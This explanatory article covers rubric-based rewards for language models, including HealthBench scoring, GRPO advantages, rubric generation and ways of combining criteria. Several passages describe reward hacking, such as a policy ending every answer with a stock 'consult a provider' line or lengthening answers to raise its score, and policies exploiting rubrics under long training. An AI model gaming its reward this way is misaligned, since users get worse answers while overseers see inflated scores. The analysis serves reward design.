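# Rubric Rewards for Language Models: Combining Criteria into One Score and Penalising Discovered Exploits

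## What a rubric reward is and why it is used

A rubric reward is a number that measures how well a language model's answer satisfies a list of written criteria, called a rubric. Developers use this number to compare finished models and to train models by reinforcing the answers that score higher. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where rubrics turn a marker's unstated sense of good work into standards that a second marker can apply with the same result.

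### From prompt to score

A worked example in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the UK government's port of a medical benchmark, shows the parts in order. First comes the prompt, the message that the model has to answer. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, that needles scare her and that she worries about low blood sugar. The model writes its answer. The rubric for this prompt has six criteria, and each carries a weight in points:

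- explains why doctors prescribe insulin, +5
- gives instructions for safety monitoring, +7
- addresses the fear of needles, +6
- recommends consulting a healthcare provider about the dose, +4
- fabricates clinical information, −8
- gives an overly complex technical explanation, −2

A second language model, the judge (many papers call it the verifier), reads the conversation and the answer and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A formula then turns the verdicts into a score. An answer that does the four useful things and neither of the harmful ones earns all 22 possible points, a score of 1.0. If the same answer skipped the needles and invented a clinical detail, it would earn 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 points, a score of 0.36.

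The last two items on the list are negative criteria, also called "pitfalls" or "negative rubrics", which name things the answer should not do. Some designs drop the formula and instead give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) call using a formula explicit aggregation and asking the judge for an overall score implicit aggregation.

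### What rubrics replace

In mathematics and programming, a developer often needs no rubric, because a program can compare the final number with the known answer or run the code against tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gunjal and colleagues point out that it is the smallest possible case of a rubric reward, with a single criterion of weight 1. The woman's question about insulin has no answer key. Many different replies would serve her well, and a reply that is accurate about the medicine can still be useless about the needles.

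Before rubrics, developers had two main ways of scoring answers like these. One is a learned preference model. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict which one they would choose, and its prediction becomes the reward. This takes many comparisons, and Gunjal and colleagues add that such models tend to rely on surface features such as length, formatting quirks and the annotators' biases. Wolfe also points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a single preference label merges every aspect of quality. A developer who wants safety to count for more than style has no weight to change.

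The cheaper alternative is to show a judge the prompt and the answer and ask only for a score from 1 to 10. This avoids the expense of collecting preferences, but nobody can see why an answer got its score. According to Wolfe, the known biases of such judges include favouring long answers, favouring their own output and giving most answers the same few scores.

A rubric gives the judge narrower questions, and some evidence suggests that this helps. Gunjal and colleagues took medical answers that practitioners had approved, made deliberately altered versions of them, and had judges of several sizes score both on the 1 to 10 scale. Judges of every size gave the approved answer the higher score more often with the rubric than without it, and the smallest judges improved most. This is a fairly easy test, because the judge only has to notice a flaw that the researchers planted, which is easier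 than ranking two honest attempts at the same question.

### HealthBench, a rubric used for evaluation

The insulin example comes from HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in May 2025. Later work on rubric rewards often tests models on it and copies its design. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The conversations simulate exchanges with patients and clinicians; some came from language models and others from people trying to make models fail. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The median rubric has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares its own Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench. Inspect Evals reports that 39 per cent of the criteria assess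 completeness and 33 per cent assess accuracy, while the rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

The judge grades one criterion per call. Its instructions, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces, require an answer to satisfy every part of a criterion that has several. They also define "met" for a negative criterion to mean that the bad behaviour is present, so a good answer should be marked "not met".

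The arithmetic is short. Let *w* be the points of a criterion, anywhere from −10 to 10 except zero, and let *z* be 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows OpenAI's protocol, computes the score of one conversation as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

A rubric score is the sum of the points an answer receives, including negative ones, divided by the total positive points available. A perfect answer therefore scores 1, and a bad one can score below zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician writes that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint and that his blood pressure is dropping. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the clinician within the first sentence or two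 to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not tell the clinician to call for help, so it received 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12.

Implementations differ in how they treat that −0.12. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* and in Inspect Evals, it stays negative and lowers the average over all conversations, and only the average is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The pseudocode of Ravichandran and colleagues raises each negative score to zero before averaging, so a few terrible answers lower a model's average less. This difference is minor for a benchmark but matters more in training.

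*ClinConsensus* calls HealthBench's scoring compensatory, meaning that a response can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easier ones. In this case, seven points for fluids offset most of the penalty for failing to send for help. Any plain sum of points allows this.

### From grading to training

To train a model on a rubric, a developer repeats the same grading in a loop. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to one prompt, the judge scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. Gunjal and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini scored them.

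Their update rule, like that of much later work on rubrics, was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics. The older method that it modifies trains a second model, typically of similar size, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. Each answer receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

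$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Take four answers with rubric scores of 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15. Their mean is 0.50 and their standard deviation is 0.25.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | +0.35 | +1.4 |
| B | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.15 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

The update makes answer A much more likely, B slightly more, C slightly less and D much less. When the reward comes only at the end, as it does here, Shao and colleagues give every token of an answer the same advantage. The sentence that earned the points and the padding around it get equal credit, so the policy can separate the two only over many groups.

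Now suppose all four answers score 0.55. Every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantages to zero in that case, so the group yields no learning signal from the reward, whether the answers are equally excellent or equally dreadful. Clipping negative scores to zero can create such a tie. If the four raw scores are −0.40, −0.30, −0.12 and −0.05 and the developer raises each to zero, the reward no longer pushes the policy away from the worst answer.

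Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages either. If each reward in the table rises by 0.10, the mean rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and the differences from the mean stay the same. Under explicit aggregation, a rubric criterion that all four answers meet adds the same amount to each reward, and one that all four miss adds nothing. Therefore, only the criteria on which the answers differ affect the update from that group, however large the weights on the others.

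### Why a high score can mislead

Training on a score, unlike evaluation alone, can lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stays level or falls. An exploit is a particular behaviour that causes this. The insulin rubric, for example, makes an exploit easy by awarding 4 points for recommending that the patient consult a healthcare provider about the dose. If many rubrics in the training set contain a similar line, a policy can raise its reward without improving its answers by ending every one with that recommendation, including answers to physicians who asked about a dose because the decision is theirs.

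Wolfe expects detailed rubrics to reduce the risk because they make judges more reliable. This is plausible, but rubrics cannot eliminate the risk, because they contain only the criteria their writers thought of and the weights they chose, and the model that applies them makes its own errors. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe exploitation as overfitting to one brittle rubric when many others would have been reasonable for the same prompt.

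HealthBench scores can differ from the quality of the answers even before anyone trains on the benchmark. Inspect Evals lists OpenAI's human baselines, in which physicians writing without AI help scored 0.13, against 0.49 for the models of April 2025. Few people would conclude that a physician's advice is only about a quarter as good as a chatbot's. The models' answers may have been better, but part of the difference is probably due to physicians leaving out things that the rubric counts. Such omissions lower the score a lot because completeness is the largest group of criteria.

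Rubric scores can also vary considerably with answer length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, applies a length correction to HealthBench Hard, the benchmark's difficult subset. The correction subtracts nearly 8 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. KMed-31B, whose answers averaged about 4,100 characters, scored 25 after the correction, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,700 characters and scored 41. Undoing the correction using these average lengths gives about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so which model ranks higher depends on whether scores are corrected for length. The longer answers were not necessarily padded, since they may contain more of what a patient needs. But a policy can very easily change the length of its answers during training.

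Anyone who trains on a rubric therefore has to decide how to combine the criteria into one number. They can add up separate verdicts, let the judge weigh the criteria, or count some criteria only when others hold. The choice affects which shortcuts raise the reward. They also have to decide what to do if they find an exploit in the trained policy's answers. The obvious remedy is to add a negative criterion against it and train again, after which the policy may either improve or learn another exploit that the rubric does not yet penalise.

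## How the criteria are written

Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but few developers can afford that for a training set of tens of thousands of prompts, so most have a strong language model write the rubrics. These rubrics depend heavily on what the model is given, which may be the prompt alone, a good answer, a good answer beside a bad one, or two very good answers.

### Four requirements

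Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI set four requirements for a rubric. It should draw on expert guidance, so that it contains the facts, reasoning steps and conclusions that a correct answer needs. It should cover several aspects of quality, including accuracy, logic, completeness, style and safety, with negative criteria for common or dangerous mistakes. It should specify how much each criterion matters, so that a factual error lowers the score more than clumsy phrasing does. Finally, a judge should be able to mark each criterion on its own, without expertise in the field and without looking anything up.

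This last requirement has the most effect on wording. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give their rubric writer an example: requiring an answer to name Ottawa is better than requiring it to mention the capital of Canada, which is a bad criterion because the judge has to supply the capital itself. The better wording lets a small, cheap judge check facts it could not supply. It also makes the rubric writer's mistakes more harmful, because if the criterion named Toronto, a judge that followed it would reward answers that name Toronto.

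### Writing from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues had no experts to write rubrics for their 40,000 or so training questions, but each question came with a reference answer. They gave a strong model the question and the reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion has a short title, a one-sentence description, a weight and one of four labels:

- Essential: a critical fact or safety check, without which the answer is invalid (weight 5)
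- Important: key reasoning, completeness or clarity (3 or 4)
- Optional: helpful style or extra depth (1 or 2)
- Pitfall: a common mistake or omission (−1 or −2)

GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, both OpenAI models. Their rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum.

One of the medical questions concerns a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning that his blood is far too acidic. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit of 40 mEq/L (the amount of base his blood lacks) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. It then recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The model turned this into seven criteria, paraphrased here:

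| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains that a partial correction comes first, to avoid complications | Important | 4 |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq before adjusting the dose | Important | 3 |
| Mentions that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 2 |
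| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 3 |
| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 |

The rubric meets the four requirements fairly well. A judge with no medical training could apply most of it, because the formula, the product and the dose are all in the text. But the dose comes straight from the reference answer, so a physician who recommended a different but defensible amount would lose 5 of the 22 available points. The rubric also counts some work twice. An answer that writes out the multiplication earns 5 points for the formula and 3 for the steps, which together are more than it earns for the dose the question asks about.

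The pitfall describes an omission, so an answer that leaves out the risks meets the criterion and loses a point. Gunjal and colleagues instruct the rubric writer to begin every pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". But a footnote in their paper describes pitfalls as positive statements, such as "The response avoids misinformation", which a good answer meets and earns credit for. Applying the footnote's scoring to the bicarbonate rubric would reward answers for leaving out the risks.

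### Physicians, reference answers and rubric writers

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether physicians or a model wrote better rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, which already had physicians' rubrics, and set aside another 1,000, called HealthBench-1k, as a test. In every rubric run, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score.

| Reward during training | Score on HealthBench-1k |
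|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, judge sees the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

The rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well as the physicians' rubrics, even though the physicians' had an advantage because the test also used rubrics from HealthBench's physicians. This is encouraging for anyone who can't hire physicians. The 1.1-point difference is too small to show that models write better rubrics, because the comparison covers one small policy and gives no margins of error.

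Expertise still matters, but a reference answer can supply most of it. Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric written without one added about 8 points over the plain 1 to 10 score, and giving it a rubric based on the reference answer added 12. The weakest rubric method scored 32.0 per cent and scoring against a reference answer got 31.7, practically a tie, although Gunjal and colleagues conclude that the rubric method is significantly better.

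Giving the rubric writer a reference answer helps more than using a better writer. The researchers trained policies on rubrics that six models wrote without reference answers. GPT-4o's rubrics produced the best policy, which scored 34.2 per cent. The other five scored between 31.1 and 32.7 per cent, and Qwen-7B-Instruct's rubrics did slightly better than those of the 32-billion-parameter version. Giving o3-mini the reference answers raised its result from 32.4 to 35.9 per cent, a larger gain than the gap between the best and worst of the six writers. Other details of the format mattered less, and leaving out the labels or the pitfalls did not lower the score.

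### A rubric for each prompt or one for all

Writing one list of criteria and using it for every prompt takes much less work. Gunjal and colleagues tried this with four equally weighted criteria: the answer should be correct, cover all the essential parts of the question, be concise and meet the user's practical needs. Policies trained on this list did worse than those trained on rubrics written for each question.

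The bicarbonate question shows the probable reason. With the generic list, the judge, gpt-4o-mini, has to work out the right dose itself to decide whether the answer is correct, as it would without a rubric. The specific rubric includes the dose to look for, 150 mEq. The generic list also gives every criterion the same weight, so part of the difference may come from the weights.

### Contrasting a preferred answer with a rejected one

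A reference answer shows what a good answer contains but not which parts make it better than a weaker one. Many datasets contain this information as pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues use such pairs to write rubrics in four steps.

First, they assemble pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some pairs come from collections that already rate several answers, with the highest-rated answer taken as preferred and the lowest-rated as rejected. For science and medicine, small models write the answers and two existing reward models rank them, so many of the preferences come from models.

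Second, a writer model extracts the prompt's explicit demands, such as a word limit or a format, which Liu and colleagues call hard rules. Third, the writer compares the two answers, lists what makes the preferred one better and turns each difference into a general principle. One of their prompts asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." Both contain a negation, so the hard rule that the sentence must be negative may not separate them. The comparison yields two principles that do separate them, which are to preserve the original meaning and to preserve the sentence's structure.

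Finally, a model reads the rubric and the two answers and predicts which answer was preferred. If it predicts wrongly, Liu and colleagues discard the rubric for that pair. This filter removes criteria that sound sensible but don't explain the preference, though it cannot remove bias in the preferences themselves. If a dataset consistently favours long answers, a rubric that rewards length will predict the preferences well and pass the filter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and data.

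They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to compare two answers using the rubric. On benchmarks that mostly test how often a judge picks the better of two answers, the pair averaged 70.1, against 57.7 for the original Qwen3-8B doing both jobs. Better rubrics may explain only part of this gain, because they trained the judge too. The gain was smaller when they used the judge to train another model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's HealthBench score rose from 21.6 to 23.8 after it learned from the judge's preferences, compared with 22.5 and 22.7 after learning from two other reward models.

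OpenRubrics disagrees with Gunjal and colleagues about what a criterion should contain. Its instructions treat any criterion that includes topic-specific facts as invalid, so they would reject "recommends about 150 mEq" and accept something like "supports its recommendation with a clear calculation". A small model can learn to write general criteria without a reference answer, and these criteria do not penalise a sound answer for differing from the reference. But a confident calculation that leads to the wrong dose can satisfy them. For questions with a definite right answer, specific criteria are safer, as long as the reference is correct.

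### From coarse criteria to fine ones

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a three-stage process that produces rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following.

The first stage resembles Gunjal and colleagues' method. A model reads the prompt and a reference answer, then writes 3 to 25 criteria, following rules about clarity, coverage and independence. In the second stage, the researchers collect rubrics from different models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so that one model's blind spots matter less. They then prompt a model to merge the rubrics and to combine two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing. For example, "verify code compiles" and "verify code compiles without warnings" stay separate.

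The third stage makes the rubric harder. A model reads two answers that already score highly and looks for differences that the current criteria miss. For example, if the rubric has a general check that code is correct, the model might add a requirement that the code handle a particular edge case efficiently. The final rubric contains both the old criteria and the new ones. For medical and writing prompts, it has more than 30 criteria on average, and Qwen3-235B, a far larger model than the policies in these experiments, scores only about 0.6.

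Li and colleagues added the stages one at a time and trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on each version of the rubrics. LLMEval-Med is a second medical benchmark.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, simple prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With reference answer and writing rules | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With several models' rubrics merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
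| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Each stage helped on both tests, but the gains are modest, and the researchers report no repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance.

A second experiment gave a larger difference. Li and colleagues kept Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions and replaced only the rubrics, and the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The new rubrics must account for the gain, but the three-stage method may not explain most of it. GPT-4o wrote the old rubrics, and much newer models wrote the new ones. Even the simple prompt in the table, with GPT-5.1 as the writer, led to a score of 60.9, although on a different set of questions. A stronger writer and longer rubrics probably explain much of the difference.

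The strict merging rule also leaves overlapping criteria in the rubric. For example, code that compiles without warnings meets both criteria about compiling and earns both weights. Repeated overlaps give a topic more weight than any single writer gave it, only because several models wrote criteria about it. The rule conflicts with Li and colleagues' principle that criteria should not overlap, though the bicarbonate rubric shows that a single writer can also write overlapping criteria.

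Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on high-scoring answers and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, slightly above GPT-5's 67.2. It had a lot of practice at this kind of test, because its training rubrics use HealthBench's format and the judge that applies them follows nearly the same grading instructions, so the higher score doesn't make it the better medical model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it scored 58.5 against GPT-5's 85.7.

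### Distinctions between very good answers

The third stage of RubricHub follows an idea that Zhang and colleagues had examined in more detail. A typical rubric separates bad answers from good ones but gives good and excellent answers the same score. This is tolerable early in training, when the policy writes many bad answers. As the policy improves, more of its answers meet every basic criterion and get the same score, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce.

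Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to care about the top of the scale. They consider training that maximises the measured reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The strength of the penalty is β, and a smaller β allows the policy to change more. They assume that the true quality of the original model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the measured reward has the same spread but may put the answers in the wrong order. If *q(u)* is the true quality of an answer whose measured reward is *u*, the trained policy's average quality is

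$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

This is a weighted average in which the weight grows exponentially with the measured reward. With β = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1.0 counts about 148 times as much as one with a reward of 0.5. The original model's average quality is 0.50, and a perfect reward raises it to 0.90. Reversing the reward's ranking of the worse half of the answers still gives 0.90 after rounding, but reversing the better half gives only 0.60. More aggressive training, with β = 0.01, lowers that to 0.51, almost the original level.

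To refine a rubric, Zhang and colleagues collect several answers to a prompt from strong models, score them with the current rubric and take the top two. GPT-4.1 reads both, identifies what separates them and revises the rubric. They then repeat the procedure with the new rubric. In their instructions, they suggest that a model should fail about half of the criteria, which leaves room for answers to score differently.

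In one example, a girl has chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose a blood clot in a vein behind the eyes and call it an emergency. Both score 18 out of 20 under the first rubric. Only one answer recommends an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis, so GPT-4.1 adds a criterion for it. This is sensible because the patient needs the scan quickly. Under the revised rubric, which also contains some other changes, the answer that recommends the scan scores 25 out of 27 and the other scores 22.

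The experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. These are the results for medical prompts, where the win rate is the share of comparisons with the stronger Qwen3-8B that the trained policy won:

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
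| Refined on four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined on four pairs from a varied set of great answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the varied set from 16 leading models. Better and more varied answers led to better policies, while a single pair of "good" answers had little effect. The HealthBench column is the stronger evidence because physicians wrote its criteria. GPT-4.1 both wrote the training rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates, so a policy could win more often by learning GPT-4.1's preferences. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both roles to keep disagreement between rubric writer and judge from affecting the comparison.

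GPT-4.1's preferences also affect the rubric itself. In OpenRubrics, the rubric writer is told which answer is labelled as preferred in the dataset, but here GPT-4.1 is given two unlabelled answers and has to judge which of their differences are improvements. At this level the differences can be small, and some may be matters of style or thoroughness that a patient would not care about.

Refinement made the rubrics better at ranking strong answers. On pairs of answers written by Qwen3-8B, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3 per cent of the time, and rubrics refined on four pairs of great answers agreed 49.2 per cent of the time. Ties counted as errors, so these figures can't be compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but they leave plenty of room for improvement. Rubrics refined on varied answers agreed only 47.9 per cent of the time but produced the best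 policy, so accuracy in ranking strong answers can't fully explain the policy's performance.

Zhang and colleagues also trained for longer than usual to see when the policies would begin to exploit their rubrics. With the original rubrics, or those refined on a single pair, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and fell quickly. With the rubrics refined on several varied pairs, performance held up much longer before declining.

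## Judging each criterion and adding up the verdicts

Explicit aggregation combines separate verdicts on a rubric's criteria into a single number using a fixed formula, as HealthBench does. *Rubric-based Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, an informal review, describes weighted sums with hand-tuned weights as the common default in training.

### What separate verdicts make possible

Suppose a model answers the bicarbonate question by applying the formula, showing the multiplication, using the patient's data correctly, noting how severe the acidosis is and explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, but doesn't state how much bicarbonate to give. This answer, A, earns 17 of the 22 positive points and scores 0.77. A reader can see from the verdicts that it lost the other five points because it left out the dose.

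A developer who thinks 5 points are too few for the dose can change the weight and calculate the effect beforehand. Raising it to 10 lowers A's score to 17/27, or 0.63. Gunjal and colleagues count this control and the readable scores as advantages of fixed sums. But they warn that the weights are hard to tune and can be brittle, and they got their best results with implicit aggregation.

Separate verdicts also show where a judge goes wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges' verdicts with the majority vote of three leading models on answers to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, agreed with the majority on 82.9 per cent of verdicts. It gave credit that the majority withheld on 10.3 per cent and withheld credit that the majority gave on 6.8 per cent. Qwen3-30B-A3B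 agreed on only 61.9 per cent, and in almost all its disagreements it gave credit that the majority withheld.

Mahmoud and colleagues then collected 53,447 cases from their training runs in which the training judge marked a criterion as met and all three reference models marked it as unmet. They had GPT-5.4 describe why each error happened and grouped the descriptions. In about a third of the cases, the criterion asked for two things and the judge accepted an answer that supplied only one. This suggests splitting such criteria in two. Nobody could work out that fix from overall scores. Some of these cases may not be errors, because the reference models also make mistakes.

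Some verdicts don't need a language model. Code can count words or check a number against the correct answer, and its verdict goes into the same sum.

### Three ways to score a negative criterion

Researchers disagree about how to include negative criteria in the sum. Let *P* be the total weight of the positive criteria and *p* the part of it that an answer earns. Let *N* be the total weight of the negative criteria, ignoring the minus signs, and *v* the part of it that comes from criteria the answer violates.

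HealthBench deducts *v* and divides by the positive weights. Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for every negative criterion that the answer avoids, and divide by all the weights together. Gunjal and colleagues phrase each pitfall positively and treat it like any other criterion. Their formula, with *c* equal to 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

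They also replace the points in the rubric with one weight per label: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The weights of all the criteria in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3.

An empty answer shows how the scores differ. It would be penalised under the rubric's own pitfall for leaving out the risks of overcorrection. A cleaner comparison replaces that pitfall with "Recommends giving all 780 mEq at once", still worth −1, which an empty answer avoids.

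| Treatment | Formula | Empty answer | Cost of violating the pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct violations | (*p* − *v*) / *P* | 0/22 = 0 | 1/22 = 0.05 |
| Credit avoidance | (*p* + *N* − *v*) / (*P* + *N*) | 1/23 = 0.04 | 1/23 = 0.04 |
| Phrase positively, with label weights | Σ*wc* / Σ*w* | 0.9/5.3 = 0.17 | 0.9/5.3 = 0.17 |

With the original pitfall, the empty answer would score −1/22 under deduction and 0 under the other two treatments, if the positive phrasing requires a mention of the risks.

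It looks wrong to give an empty answer 17 per cent, but under GRPO this does no harm by itself. The score that credits avoidance is a rescaled and shifted version of the score that deducts violations:

$$r_{\text{avoid}} = \frac{P}{P+N}\,r_{\text{deduct}} + \frac{N}{P+N}$$

Write this as *a* · *r* + *b*. The offset *b* is the same for every answer to the prompt, so, like any constant, it leaves the advantages unchanged. The factor *a* disappears when GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

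$$A_i = \frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\,\text{mean}(r) + b)}{a\,\text{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A criterion's effect on training depends on the gap in score between violating and meeting it, compared with the gaps on the other criteria. With the same weights and verdicts, deducting for violations and crediting avoidance therefore train the policy identically. Phrasing the pitfall positively would also leave training unchanged if Gunjal and colleagues had kept the points, but they use label weights instead. The change raises the penalty for violating the pitfall from a fifth to nine tenths of the penalty for missing an essential criterion.

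The offset still matters outside the GRPO formula. If a developer raises negative scores to zero before training, deducted scores no longer distinguish between responses that fell below zero, while avoidance scores still do. Scores from different papers also become hard to compare. The insulin rubric has 22 positive points and 10 negative ones, so crediting avoidance would give a blank reply to the frightened patient 10/32, or 0.31, instead of 0. A developer who discards prompts on which the policy already scores above a threshold would need a different threshold for each treatment.

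### Making up for a missing dose

Answer B, a shorter answer to the bicarbonate question, applies the formula, recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours and explains why the first correction is only partial. It leaves out everything else that earns points.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains the partial correction | 4 | 4 | 4 |
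| Shows the multiplication | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total out of 22** | | **17 (0.77)** | **14 (0.64)** |

The question was how much bicarbonate to give, and only B answers it. A still scores higher, because it loses 5 points on the dose but gains 8 on three easier criteria. HealthBench's haemophilia example shows the same kind of compensation. If both answers appear in the same GRPO group, A receives the larger advantage. A also scores higher when the pitfall enters the sum differently, by 0.78 to 0.65 if avoiding it earns credit and by 0.81 to 0.68 with the label weights.

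Compensation is often harmless and, for some criteria, desirable. An answer that skips the remark about the base deficit but explains the treatment better should be able to score higher. Compensation becomes a problem when one criterion determines whether the others have any value. A's careful working ends at 780 mEq, and a reader who takes that as the dose could give five times the recommended amount.

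B beats A once the dose is worth more than 8 points. But an answer that gave only the dose would not beat A unless the dose were worth more than 17 points, the total for all the other positive criteria. At 18 points, the dose would make up over half of the total, and a policy could still compensate for missing the formula, which the rubric also calls essential. With a sum, missing an important criterion can lower the score a lot, but it takes extreme weights to make that criterion indispensable.

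### One call for each criterion or one for all

In explicit aggregation, a developer can call the judge once per criterion, as HealthBench does, or give it the whole rubric in one call and ask for a separate verdict on each criterion. Both methods are explicit because a formula adds up the verdicts. A single call becomes implicit aggregation only when the judge returns an overall score instead of the separate verdicts.

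The informal review estimates that scoring *k* criteria costs roughly *k* times as much as asking for one overall score. The difference is much smaller when separate calls for each criterion are compared with a single call that returns every verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested both methods with three inexpensive commercial judges on 5,003 combinations of an item and a criterion, taken from benchmarks with human judgments. Separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much, because the judge has to reason about each criterion and explain its verdict either way, and two of the three providers charged less for the instructions repeated in every request. Even on dialogues with ten criteria each, separate calls to the most expensive judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cost about 2.5 times as much as a single call.

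The method hardly affected agreement with the human judgments. Of 27 comparisons, one for each judge on each of nine sets of items, 16 showed that the two methods were within 5 points of each other and 7 were inconclusive. In the other four, reading the whole rubric raised agreement by about 6 points for two judges on learners' essays, but lowered it by 5.3 points for one judge on long answers to everyday questions and by 4.5 points for another on assistants' replies. Only the gains on essays remained significant in the main test after correction for the number of comparisons.

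Although the two methods were similarly accurate, the judges' verdicts differed between them in 12 to 24 per cent of cases. Some of those verdicts would probably have changed if the researchers had simply repeated the same call. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, found something similar when they put 25 unrelated items, rather than the criteria of one rubric, into a prompt. Regrouping the items changed 11 to 22 per cent of decisions on harmful comments and short exam answers but barely changed the judges' overall performance against human labels. The model's own earlier verdicts caused part of the effect. If the same happens within a rubric, an early generous verdict could make later ones more generous and reverse the ranking of two answers in a GRPO group.

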